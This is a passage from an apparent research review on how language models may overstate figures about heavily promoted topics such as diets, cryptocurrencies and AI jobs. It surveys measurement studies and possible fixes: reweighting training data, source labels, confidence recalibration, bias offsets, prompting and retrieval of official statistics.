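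Most of these tests measure whether claims or advice are correct, not whether numbers are too high. A model can correctly answer that a ketogenic diet does not cure diabetes and still give 12 kg as the weight people lose on it when trials show 5 kg. It can also generate text supporting a false cure without giving any number.

Most of the tests that measure numbers concern the contents of food. In *Assessment of large language model chatbots for hemodialysis meal planning*, four chatbots planned meals for 50 kidney patients and stated what the meals contained. Their figures for calories, protein and fibre differed from those in government databases by 20.9% on average, and their figures for minerals by 36.8%. All four underestimated potassium and phosphorus, which is dangerous for people whose kidneys cannot remove these minerals. *Artificial intelligence diet plans underestimate nutrient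 intake compared to dietitians in adolescents* also found that AI figures were too low.

Some of the better results depend on a lenient standard. *Large language models in clinical nutrition* describes a test in which 97% of ChatGPT's calorie estimates were within 40% of official values, so any estimate from 120 to 280 calories would pass for a 200-calorie food. These errors show that models' nutritional figures can be well off even without hype, since nobody promotes figures such as the potassium content of potatoes.

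No known study links the amount or slant of diet coverage in training text to inflated estimates of weight loss from language models. None is known to compare models' estimates for ketogenic diets, fasting or supplements with a meta-analysis, which pools the results of several trials.

### Overstated study findings

A model could also exaggerate a diet's effects because it overstates research in general. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries from ten models with the original texts. They looked for three ways of broadening a conclusion: dropping a quantity or a limit on who it covers, changing the past tense to the present, and turning a finding into a recommendation. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained such a broad conclusion. The table shows how many of the summaries contained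 one.

| Model | Simple request for a summary | Request that also told the model to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

Asking for accuracy made three of the four models worse. The Claude models did not differ significantly from the abstracts, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet's summaries contained broad conclusions twice as often as the abstracts (40 compared with 20).

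The researchers also compared three models' summaries of full articles with summaries by medical experts. The odds that a summary contained a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high for the models. For example, if 40% of the experts' summaries had one, about 76% of the models' summaries would.

One abstract supported the Mediterranean diet for people who already had heart disease. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's summary recommended considering it as a "preferred dietary approach" for them. In another case, a trial found that the drug dulaglutide improved blood sugar control over 26 weeks in young people with diabetes, without affecting their body mass index. Llama 3.3 described the drug simply as an effective and safe treatment option.

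These summaries broaden the claims but do not inflate any figures. Dropping a time limit could still lead to a numeric error, for instance if a model gave the weight loss after 12 weeks as the usual result of a diet. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that human raters prefer confident, widely applicable answers and that post-training reinforces this, but they did not test the explanation. Because the models were given the original text, the result can be explained without slanted training text about a particular topic. A test of whether diet hype affects models' figures would have to separate the effect of coverage from this general tendency to broaden claims.

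### A test with paired diets

Researchers could test whether heavy promotion affects models' figures by using pairs of diets that produce similar weight loss in trials but differ greatly in how often a public training corpus mentions them. They would ask models trained on that corpus, without web search, for the average loss at 12 months and a 90% interval, then compare the answers with a meta-analysis. The question would have to specify whether the average covers everyone who started the diet or only those who kept to it, and whether it is the total loss or the loss beyond that of a comparison group.

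Suppose the true average is 5 kg for both diets in a pair. A model estimates 8 kg for the famous diet, with an interval of 7–9 kg, and 6 kg for the obscure one, with an interval of 4–8 kg. The signed errors are +60% and +20%, leaving a difference of 40 percentage points to explain. The model is also overconfident about the famous diet. Its interval for that diet misses the true value by 2 kg and has a Winkler score of 2 + 20 × 2 = 42, compared with 4 for the obscure diet, whose interval contains the true value.

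Mention counts would not show whether volume or slant caused the difference. Researchers could measure slant by scoring a sample of the documents about each diet. *FakeSpotter* (2026) describes a suitable tool, Diet-MisRAT, in which a language model rates diet content for inaccuracy, incompleteness, deceptiveness and potential harm. Researchers could then choose some pairs of diets that differ mainly in the number of documents and others that differ mainly in slant.

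Research on rare diseases shows the limits of matching. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) compared less rare diseases with extremely rare ones that had similar numbers of case reports. The models' advantage on the less rare diseases hardly changed, from 0.159 before matching to 0.151 after. The paper still does not claim to have separated how common a disease is from how much text about it the models were trained on, because case reports are only a stand-in for training text. Researchers could count text about diets directly in a public corpus, but famous diets also tend to have more trials, and accurate reports of those trials could offset the promotion.

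Testing one diet with and without its name would avoid the need to find matching diets. *ChatGPT‐4o for Weight Management* defines a ketogenic diet as one high in fat with less than 50 grams of carbohydrate a day, or 5–10% of the diet. Half of the prompts could ask for expected weight loss using the name, and the other half using only the description. The true weight loss would be the same in both, so a higher estimate with the name would be an effect of the label. Equal estimates would be harder to interpret, because the model might have recognized the diet from its description.

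## Changing the training data or correcting the answers

Reweighting changes how much each kind of text counts in training, while post-hoc correction adjusts the trained model's answers. Researchers have mostly developed both for purposes other than correcting hype, so their likely effect on numbers about heavily promoted topics must largely be inferred.

### Reweighting promotional text

The weight of a kind of text is the share a developer wants it to have, divided by the share it has now:

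weight = target share / observed share

To reverse the proportions in the invented corpus of 800 promotional and 200 sober documents about an asset, a developer would give promotional documents a weight of 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25 and sober ones a weight of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. The model would train on a quarter of the promotional documents and on each sober one four times. If its answers follow the new proportions, their mean is 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 5% = 16%, down from 49%, and the most likely answer changes from 60% to the true 5%.

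Cutting documents evenly across the topic would leave the mean at 49%, because the mix of slants would stay the same. To correct the figure for the asset itself, the developer has to sort documents by slant.

Even with sorting, the mean falls slowly. An answer of 16% still has a signed error of +220%, and the mean drops below 6% only when promotional documents make up less than 2% of the mix.

Real models seem to follow the proportions in their training data at least roughly. In *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026), researchers fine-tuned four small models on two conflicting answers to the same questions, and the models gave the two answers nearly equal probability (0.43 and 0.41 in GPT-2 XL, for example). Krestnikov's models also favoured a false rule more often as its share of the corpus grew.

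*Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models* (2023) describes an experiment in which researchers reweighted language datasets to remove misleading links between particular words and the correct labels, then fine-tuned models on them. On two of the datasets, the evidence of bias weakened but remained very strong. Small models trained from scratch on the reweighted data were also biased, so earlier training could not fully explain the bias. A developer who balances promotional and sober pages may likewise leave other misleading patterns in place.

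### Why the target is hard to choose

The formula needs a target share, which can't be derived from the corpus. To correct for volume, the developer has to decide whether a topic's share of the text should match its share of jobs, spending or something else, and correcting for slant requires knowing which documents exaggerate. Suppose the asset had actually returned 60%, and the 200 documents that gave 5% were too low. The same weights would then move the mean from 49% to 16%, and the signed error from −18% to −73%.

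If a developer knows the true return, adding documents that state it would be simpler than reweighting the training data. Reweighting is more useful for figures that nobody has checked, but it then relies on promotional text being more likely to contain wrong figures. A page that exaggerates a coin's returns may still give the correct launch date and technical details.

Discarding promotional pages therefore also discards facts. In the example, the model is not trained on 600 of the 800 promotional documents. Models tend to recall facts better when those facts appear more often in the training data, so losing these pages could make the model's answers to other questions about the asset less accurate.

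Repeating the sober pages also has limits. *Olmix* (Chen, Murray and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which up to four passes through the same text did negligible harm compared with fresh text. A weight of 4 is just within that limit, but if only 50 of the 1,000 documents were sober, an 80% target would need a weight of 16. Reweighting is therefore least practical for topics where promotional text most outnumbers sober text.

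### How developers mix topics

Developers already reweight training text, but to improve general performance. In *DoReMi*, an influential early method, Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023) trained a small model with 280 million parameters to find weights for the parts of the Pile, such as Wikipedia and books. Their technique aims to improve the parts a model predicts worst, and it does not check whether the text is true. They then used the weights to train a model 30 times as large, which reached the accuracy of a model trained on the default mix in 2.6 times fewer steps.

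*Organize the Web* applied the idea to its 24 topics and 24 formats. The researchers trained 512 small models on different random mixes and fitted a statistical model that predicts benchmark performance from the mix. They then searched for the mix with the best predicted results on the benchmarks MMLU (exam-style questions) and HellaSwag (questions about how everyday situations continue). The table shows some of the resulting weights.

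| Kind of text | Share of the corpus | Share in the chosen mix | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic: science and technology | 4.1% | 25.5% | 6.1 |
| Topic: health | 6.5% | 7.1% | 1.1 |
| Topic: finance and business | 7.5% | 3.5% | 0.5 |
| Format: academic writing | 2.7% | 16.9% | 6.3 |
| Format: product pages | 11.5% | 5.3% | 0.5 |
| Format: news from companies and other organizations | 3.4% | 0.6% | 0.2 |

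Larger models trained on a mix that combined the topic and format weights averaged 54.6% on nine benchmarks, compared with 51.6% for those trained on the original corpus. The mix also cut product pages and press releases, two of the most promotional formats, although the researchers were not trying to reduce promotion.

The method would affect heavily promoted topics unevenly. None of its 24 topic categories is specific to cryptocurrency, AI or diets, and it multiplies each page's topic weight by its format weight. A page selling a cryptocurrency belongs under finance and would keep only about a fifth of its original share. A page selling an AI tool could become nearly three times as common if the classifier put it under science and technology, because that topic's large weight outweighs the format's small one.

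The weights also depend heavily on the benchmark. The weight for science and technology would be 6.4 for MMLU alone and 0.5 for HellaSwag alone. *Organize the Web* acknowledges that its categories do not capture factual errors, which a filter that scores individual documents might detect better. It also notes that Meta's developers reduced "over-represented" data when training Llama 3. That goal is closer to correcting an outsized volume of text.

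More recent methods have the same kind of goal. Chen, Murray and colleagues developed one for Olmo 3, a family of open models. It chooses the mix that gives the best average score on 52 tasks in mathematics, code and common sense, based on the probability a model gives to the correct answer. In tests, their best mix matched the performance of the original proportions in about a third of the training steps. *LinMix* (2026) uses up to 288 combinations of topic and format, so a developer could treat product pages about finance differently from academic writing about finance. It too optimizes predictions on benchmarks and on another text collection.

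A developer could adapt these methods to address hype by adding questions with official answers, such as salaries and trial results, to the tasks they optimize for. But the developer would need to change the score, because it depends only on the probability the model gives to the exact answer. If the true return is 5%, two models that give that answer the same probability get the same score, even if one gives all the remaining probability to 6% and the other gives it to 60%.

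Small test models may also be a poor guide to how a data mix affects the numbers a larger model gives. Chen, Murray and colleagues found that models with at least 15 million parameters ranked mixes much as models with a billion parameters did, but models that small can recall few salaries or returns. *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026) adds that how much each kind of text matters depends on the amount of training data, so the mix that looks best in small runs may not be best in a full one.

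### Training with source labels

Developers could keep promotional text but limit its influence by labeling each document with its source, such as a web address at the top. A model could learn to associate promoters' sites with 60% and a regulator's site with 5%, and a user could then put the regulator's address in the prompt to try to get the lower figure.

In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, the researchers included web addresses in the first 90% of training and left them out of the last 10%, so that the model would also work without them. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way matched the average benchmark score of one trained normally on 50% more text. On TruthfulQA, which tests for common falsehoods, it scored 38.5%, compared with 35.2% for a model trained normally on the same amount of text.

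The model scored 7.3 percentage points higher on a set of commonsense questions when the prompt began with the web address of a trivia site than when it began with that of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. Training with meaningless codes in place of the addresses still worked, which suggests that labels help mainly by grouping documents from the same source. Developers might therefore not need to rate every site for reliability.

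Labels probably need to be specific. *Beyond URLs* (2025) reports that fine-grained labels made training more efficient, but coarse ones made no noticeable difference. In *MAPLE* (2026), researchers trained models on news and asked questions whose correct answers depend on location. Keeping the source information in training gave a modest but consistent benefit beyond that of supplying it with the question. The researchers suggest that labels for the date or type of source could also help.

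The most direct evidence on source reliability comes from *Taken out of context* (2023), in which researchers fine-tuned models on conflicting descriptions of chatbots from two named news sources. Other training examples had no source label but agreed with one source more often than the other. After training, the models gave the more reliable source's answers in every condition tested.

On a heavily promoted topic, most of the text may agree with the promoters. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) found in *Formality is Favored* that when training texts conflict, models favour formal writing and writing with few spelling errors. The researchers traced this to a more general tendency to favour text that shares features with the majority view's texts, and they could create or erase such preferences by changing which texts agreed. If most articles about an asset repeat a promoter's figure, a model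 could learn to favour promoters' claims over the regulator's.

Labels can also make a model easier for users to steer, including towards untruthful content, as *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) warns. A question that quotes a coin's own website might pull the answer towards the promoted figure.

No known study has tested whether topic mixing or source labels change the signed error of a model's estimates. The experiments measure benchmark accuracy, training efficiency, offensive language and choices between competing answers. They are evidence that the mix and labelling of training text affect what a model learns, but not that either method would correct its estimate of a salary or an investment return.

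### Correcting confidence

Researchers have more direct evidence that they can correct a model's confidence after training. In *Popular but Wrong*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) asked up to six models who directed a film, who performed a song and where a basketball player was born. They measured an answer's popularity by the number of Wikipedia language editions with a page on it. They also counted the Wikipedia documents that mention both the answer and the question's subject. They measured a model's confidence as the average probability it gave to the tokens of its answer.

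They conclude that wrong answers tend to be more popular than the right ones or to be mentioned more often with the subject. Their figures for wrong answers from a 2023 version of ChatGPT are more mixed.

| Question | Median popularity of the right answer | Median popularity of ChatGPT's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Film director | 21 | 5 |
| Song performer | 31.5 | 39 |
| Player's birthplace | 75 | 186 |

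When ChatGPT named the wrong director, it usually named someone less famous than the correct one. The preference for popular answers was clear only for birthplaces, where the models were least accurate and ChatGPT kept naming the same well-known cities.

The link between popularity and confidence was more consistent for films and songs. ChatGPT was more confident in a wrong answer if that answer often appeared in the same documents as the film or song. After adjusting for the other popularity measures, the rank correlations were 0.50 for films and 0.66 for songs. They were weaker in most other models but did not shrink with model size. The correlations for birthplaces were close to zero.

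Ni and colleagues then trained a small neural network to predict whether an answer was right from the language model's confidence and the popularity measures. They trained it on half of the questions and tested it on the other half. For comparison, they tested standard recalibration methods, which use only the language model's confidence. The table includes the best of these.

| Method | Average confidence in wrong answers | ECE | Answers correctly sorted into right and wrong |
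|---|---|---|---|
| Original confidence | 0.765 | 0.356 | 77.1% |
| Recalibration without popularity | 0.305 | 0.038 | 77.1% |
| Correction with popularity | 0.254 | 0.050 | 83.7% |

Most of the improvement in calibration did not depend on popularity. A network of the same design that used only the model's confidence reached an ECE of 0.052. Adding popularity made the network better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The correction worked less well on new kinds of question. When the researchers trained the network on some datasets and tested it on another, the ECE was 0.147 with the popularity measure and 0.137 without it. A developer would therefore need questions with known answers on the topic being corrected.

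The correction changes the model's confidence but not its estimate. If the model's confidence in the invented 60% return fell from 80% to 25%, the user would know to be careful, but the answer would still be 60%.

The correction might not lower the confidence. In these datasets, right answers appeared with the subject more often than wrong ones did. When ChatGPT named a film's director, the correct names appeared with the film in a median of nine Wikipedia documents, and the wrong names in two. The network can therefore learn to treat a strong association as a sign of a right answer. For the invented asset, the false figure appears with the asset's name in 800 documents and the true one in 200, so the correction could raise confidence in the wrong figure. Ni and colleagues studied names and places, and did not test numbers or heavily promoted subjects.

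### Dividing out a known bias

An offset corrects the estimate itself. If tests show that a model's numbers on a topic are too high by a known percentage, a user can divide the bias out:

corrected estimate = original estimate / (1 + bias)

In the title-swap test of AI jobs, the models' response to AI titles was 7.32% larger than the official wages implied. Dividing by 1.0732 to correct for this would lower an estimate of $150,000 for an AI job to about $139,800. This removes only the extra error for AI titles. The models also overestimated pay in the comparison jobs by a few per cent, so the corrected figure might still be slightly above the official one.

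The offset is only as accurate as its benchmark, and the official wages may understate the real premium for AI skills because of how officials calculate them. The table shows the effect the offset would have under different real premiums, assuming the model's number for the comparison job is correct.

| Real pay premium for the AI title | Error before the offset | Error after the offset |
|---|---|---|
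| 0% | +10.2% | +2.7% |
| 2.66% (official records) | +7.3% | 0% |
| 10% | +0.2% | −6.7% |
| 15% | −4.2% | −10.7% |

At a real premium of 10%, the correction creates the error, and at 15% it makes an existing error worse.

Correcting every model by the average bias also fails when the size of the bias differs between models. In the test on degrees, *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* reports that all 11 models overestimated AI programmes relative to others, and that the overall result stayed positive and statistically significant whichever single model the researchers left out. But the excess was 92% for Claude Sonnet 5 and only 7% for Qwen3.6-27B. Dividing every estimate by 1.2847, to remove the average excess, would leave Claude Sonnet 5 with an excess of about 49% (1.92 / 1.2847 = 1.49) and Qwen3.6-27B with a shortfall of about 17%.

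A separate offset for each model would solve that problem until the next version came out. The excess on degrees also differed between years, so an offset based on 2023 would have been much too small for 2024. Because an offset changes every estimate by the same percentage, it cannot correct a model that is 20% too high for one AI job and 5% too low for another.

### Changing the prompt

Users can also try to get better numbers by asking a model for several estimates and averaging them. In research on people, the average of several guesses is sometimes more accurate than a single guess. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, tested this method on models that included Claude Sonnet 5.5 and a version of GPT-6.1. The prompt asked for five estimates, each with a weight for how likely it was to be right, and Jhang took the weighted average.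 In one example, a model estimated the chance that a keen hiker and birdwatcher was a long-haul truck driver who belonged to a birdwatching club. It answered 2% when asked directly, and its five estimates averaged 1.925%.

The effect of asking for five estimates depended on the model and the task. One test showed the model a random number, which should have had no influence, and then asked for factual quantities. Asking for five estimates made Qwen3-8B's answers follow the random number much less, but made gpt-oss-120b's answers follow it more. In another test, the prompt revealed that an event had happened and then asked how likely it was. With five estimates, gpt-oss-120b's error rose by 10.7 percentage points, while Claude Sonnet 5.5's fell by 4.2 points.

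A further experiment measured the effect of asking for weights separately from the effect of using them. Asking for several estimates with weights, rather than without them, increased the error by 2.75 points on probability calculations and by 2.05 points on problems that described the same facts positively or negatively. It also widened the gap between the answers to the two descriptions by 3.88 points. Using the weights instead of a plain average of the same estimates changed these figures by less than 0.1 points, so the increases came almost entirely from the request. Brief step-by-step arithmetic brought the error close to zero, but only on problems where the prompt contained all the necessary numbers.

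Averaging is also unlikely to correct an error that comes from slanted text, because all five estimates come from the same model. If the model has learned that the invented asset returned 60%, its five estimates might be 50%, 55%, 60%, 65% and 70%, which average 60%.

Telling a model to be rational has had small effects. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models 16 questions that psychologists had used to reveal human biases. They then told the models to think as a rational investor who follows expected utility theory, the standard economic account of rational choice. The share of rational answers rose by 4.3 percentage points on questions about preferences and by 3.3 points on questions about beliefs.

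More detailed instructions did not help. On three questions about risky choices, a four-step procedure for calculating expected utility had no benefit. Adding a summary of known human biases, with an instruction to avoid them, lowered the share of rational answers by about 29 percentage points. In the 1978 study of causes of death, warning people about publicity did not improve their estimates either. The models tested date from 2022 to 2024, and newer ones may follow such instructions better. The questions tested reasoning about gambles and evidence, so the results do not show whether a prompt can correct a fact that a model has learned wrongly.

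*Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) compared more than 30 forecasting prompts, including some with warnings against overconfidence. Only two had a statistically significant effect overall, and both made the forecasts worse. One was an instruction to use Bayesian reasoning, which means starting from a base rate and updating it with evidence.

A prompt can also improve accuracy without correcting for hype. In *Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?* (2024), the simplest prompt did best, apparently because it produced low probabilities and most of the events in the test did not happen. Prompts that described forecasting strategies raised the probabilities and so reduced accuracy. Similarly, telling a model to be sceptical about cryptocurrency could improve its numbers just by lowering all of them. Researchers could check for this by telling the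 model to be sceptical about ordinary assets too. If those estimates fell below the true values, the prompt would not have corrected hype.

### Supplying base rates

Jhang's results suggest that current models use a base rate well when the prompt gives them one. In a typical problem, 10% of a group had a condition, and a test detected 90% of cases but also gave a positive result for 10% of people without it. The probability that someone who tests positive has the condition is 50%, because true and false positives are equally common. When asked directly for the probability in problems like this, the models came close to the correct answers.

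Stating the true base rate in the prompt could help with questions about how common something is. In the earlier example, 50 of 1,000 new firms are AI firms, but 500 of the 1,450 articles are about them. Suppose a firm's description mentions "smart software", as do the descriptions of 90% of AI firms and 10% of others. Using the numbers of firms, the odds that it is an AI firm are 50 × 0.9 to 950 × 0.1, or 45 to 95, a probability of 32%. A model that used the numbers of articles instead would get odds of 450 to 95, a probability of 83%. It would avoid this error if it used the base rate given in the prompt.

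In the study of forecasting prompts, telling the model to start with a base rate did not significantly improve its forecasts. Such an instruction does not supply the rate, and a model that has to recall it from slanted text may only repeat the original error.

More information can also make forecasts worse. When Bini and colleagues asked models to predict the next values in a series of numbers, giving the larger models details of how the series was generated made their forecasts more biased. A relevant base rate is simpler information, but its effect on heavily promoted topics still needs testing.

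### Retrieving official figures

Software can also look up the answer. In *Knowing When to Ask*, Radhakrishnan, Chen and colleagues (2024) connected models to Data Commons, a public collection of statistics from bodies such as the United Nations and national census offices. In one version, they trained the model to write questions to the database as it composed its answer. In the other, the software found relevant tables and added them to the prompt. Both versions made the models' answers to statistical questions more accurate.

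Using recorded figures to correct a model's answer addresses the estimate directly, but only where a suitable record exists. A database can supply the average pay of software developers more easily than the average return of everyone who bought a particular cryptocurrency. Official figures can also measure something slightly different from what the user wants, and the prevailing wages for AI jobs may be an example.

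Software can also combine a model's estimate with a few real records, which Renda and colleagues found was usually better than using the records alone. The result depends on the model's confidence. Suppose a model estimates a return of 60%, and a sample of real accounts gives 5% with a standard error of 2 points. A standard method weights each figure by one divided by its squared uncertainty. If the model's stated uncertainty is 10 points, the combined estimate is about 7%. If it is 1 point, the combined estimate is 49%. Correcting the model's confidence can therefore improve the combined estimate.

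A general web search is riskier than an official database because it can return the same promotional pages that slanted the training text. If a search picked three documents at random from the 800 promotional and 200 sober ones, the chance that all three were promotional would be 0.8³, or 51%. With ten documents, the chance would be 11%. Real search engines do not pick at random, and could do better or worse depending on whether they rank official sources above popular ones.

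Asking the model to judge its sources may not solve the problem. *ConflictScore* (2026) notes that retrieved pages can range from authoritative references to conspiracy websites. In a preliminary experiment, a model rated the trustworthiness of the pages before revising its answers, but its score on TruthfulQA rose only from 85.03 to 85.19. *The SMeL Test* sets a stricter standard, that a model should decline to answer if its only source is clearly untrustworthy. Declining would prevent some false figures, but the model might still trust a promoter's page that looks like a financial report.

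Search did help in the study of Chinese companies, apparently because it found critical news that the American model lacked. It may find no such news about a coin that only its promoters write about.
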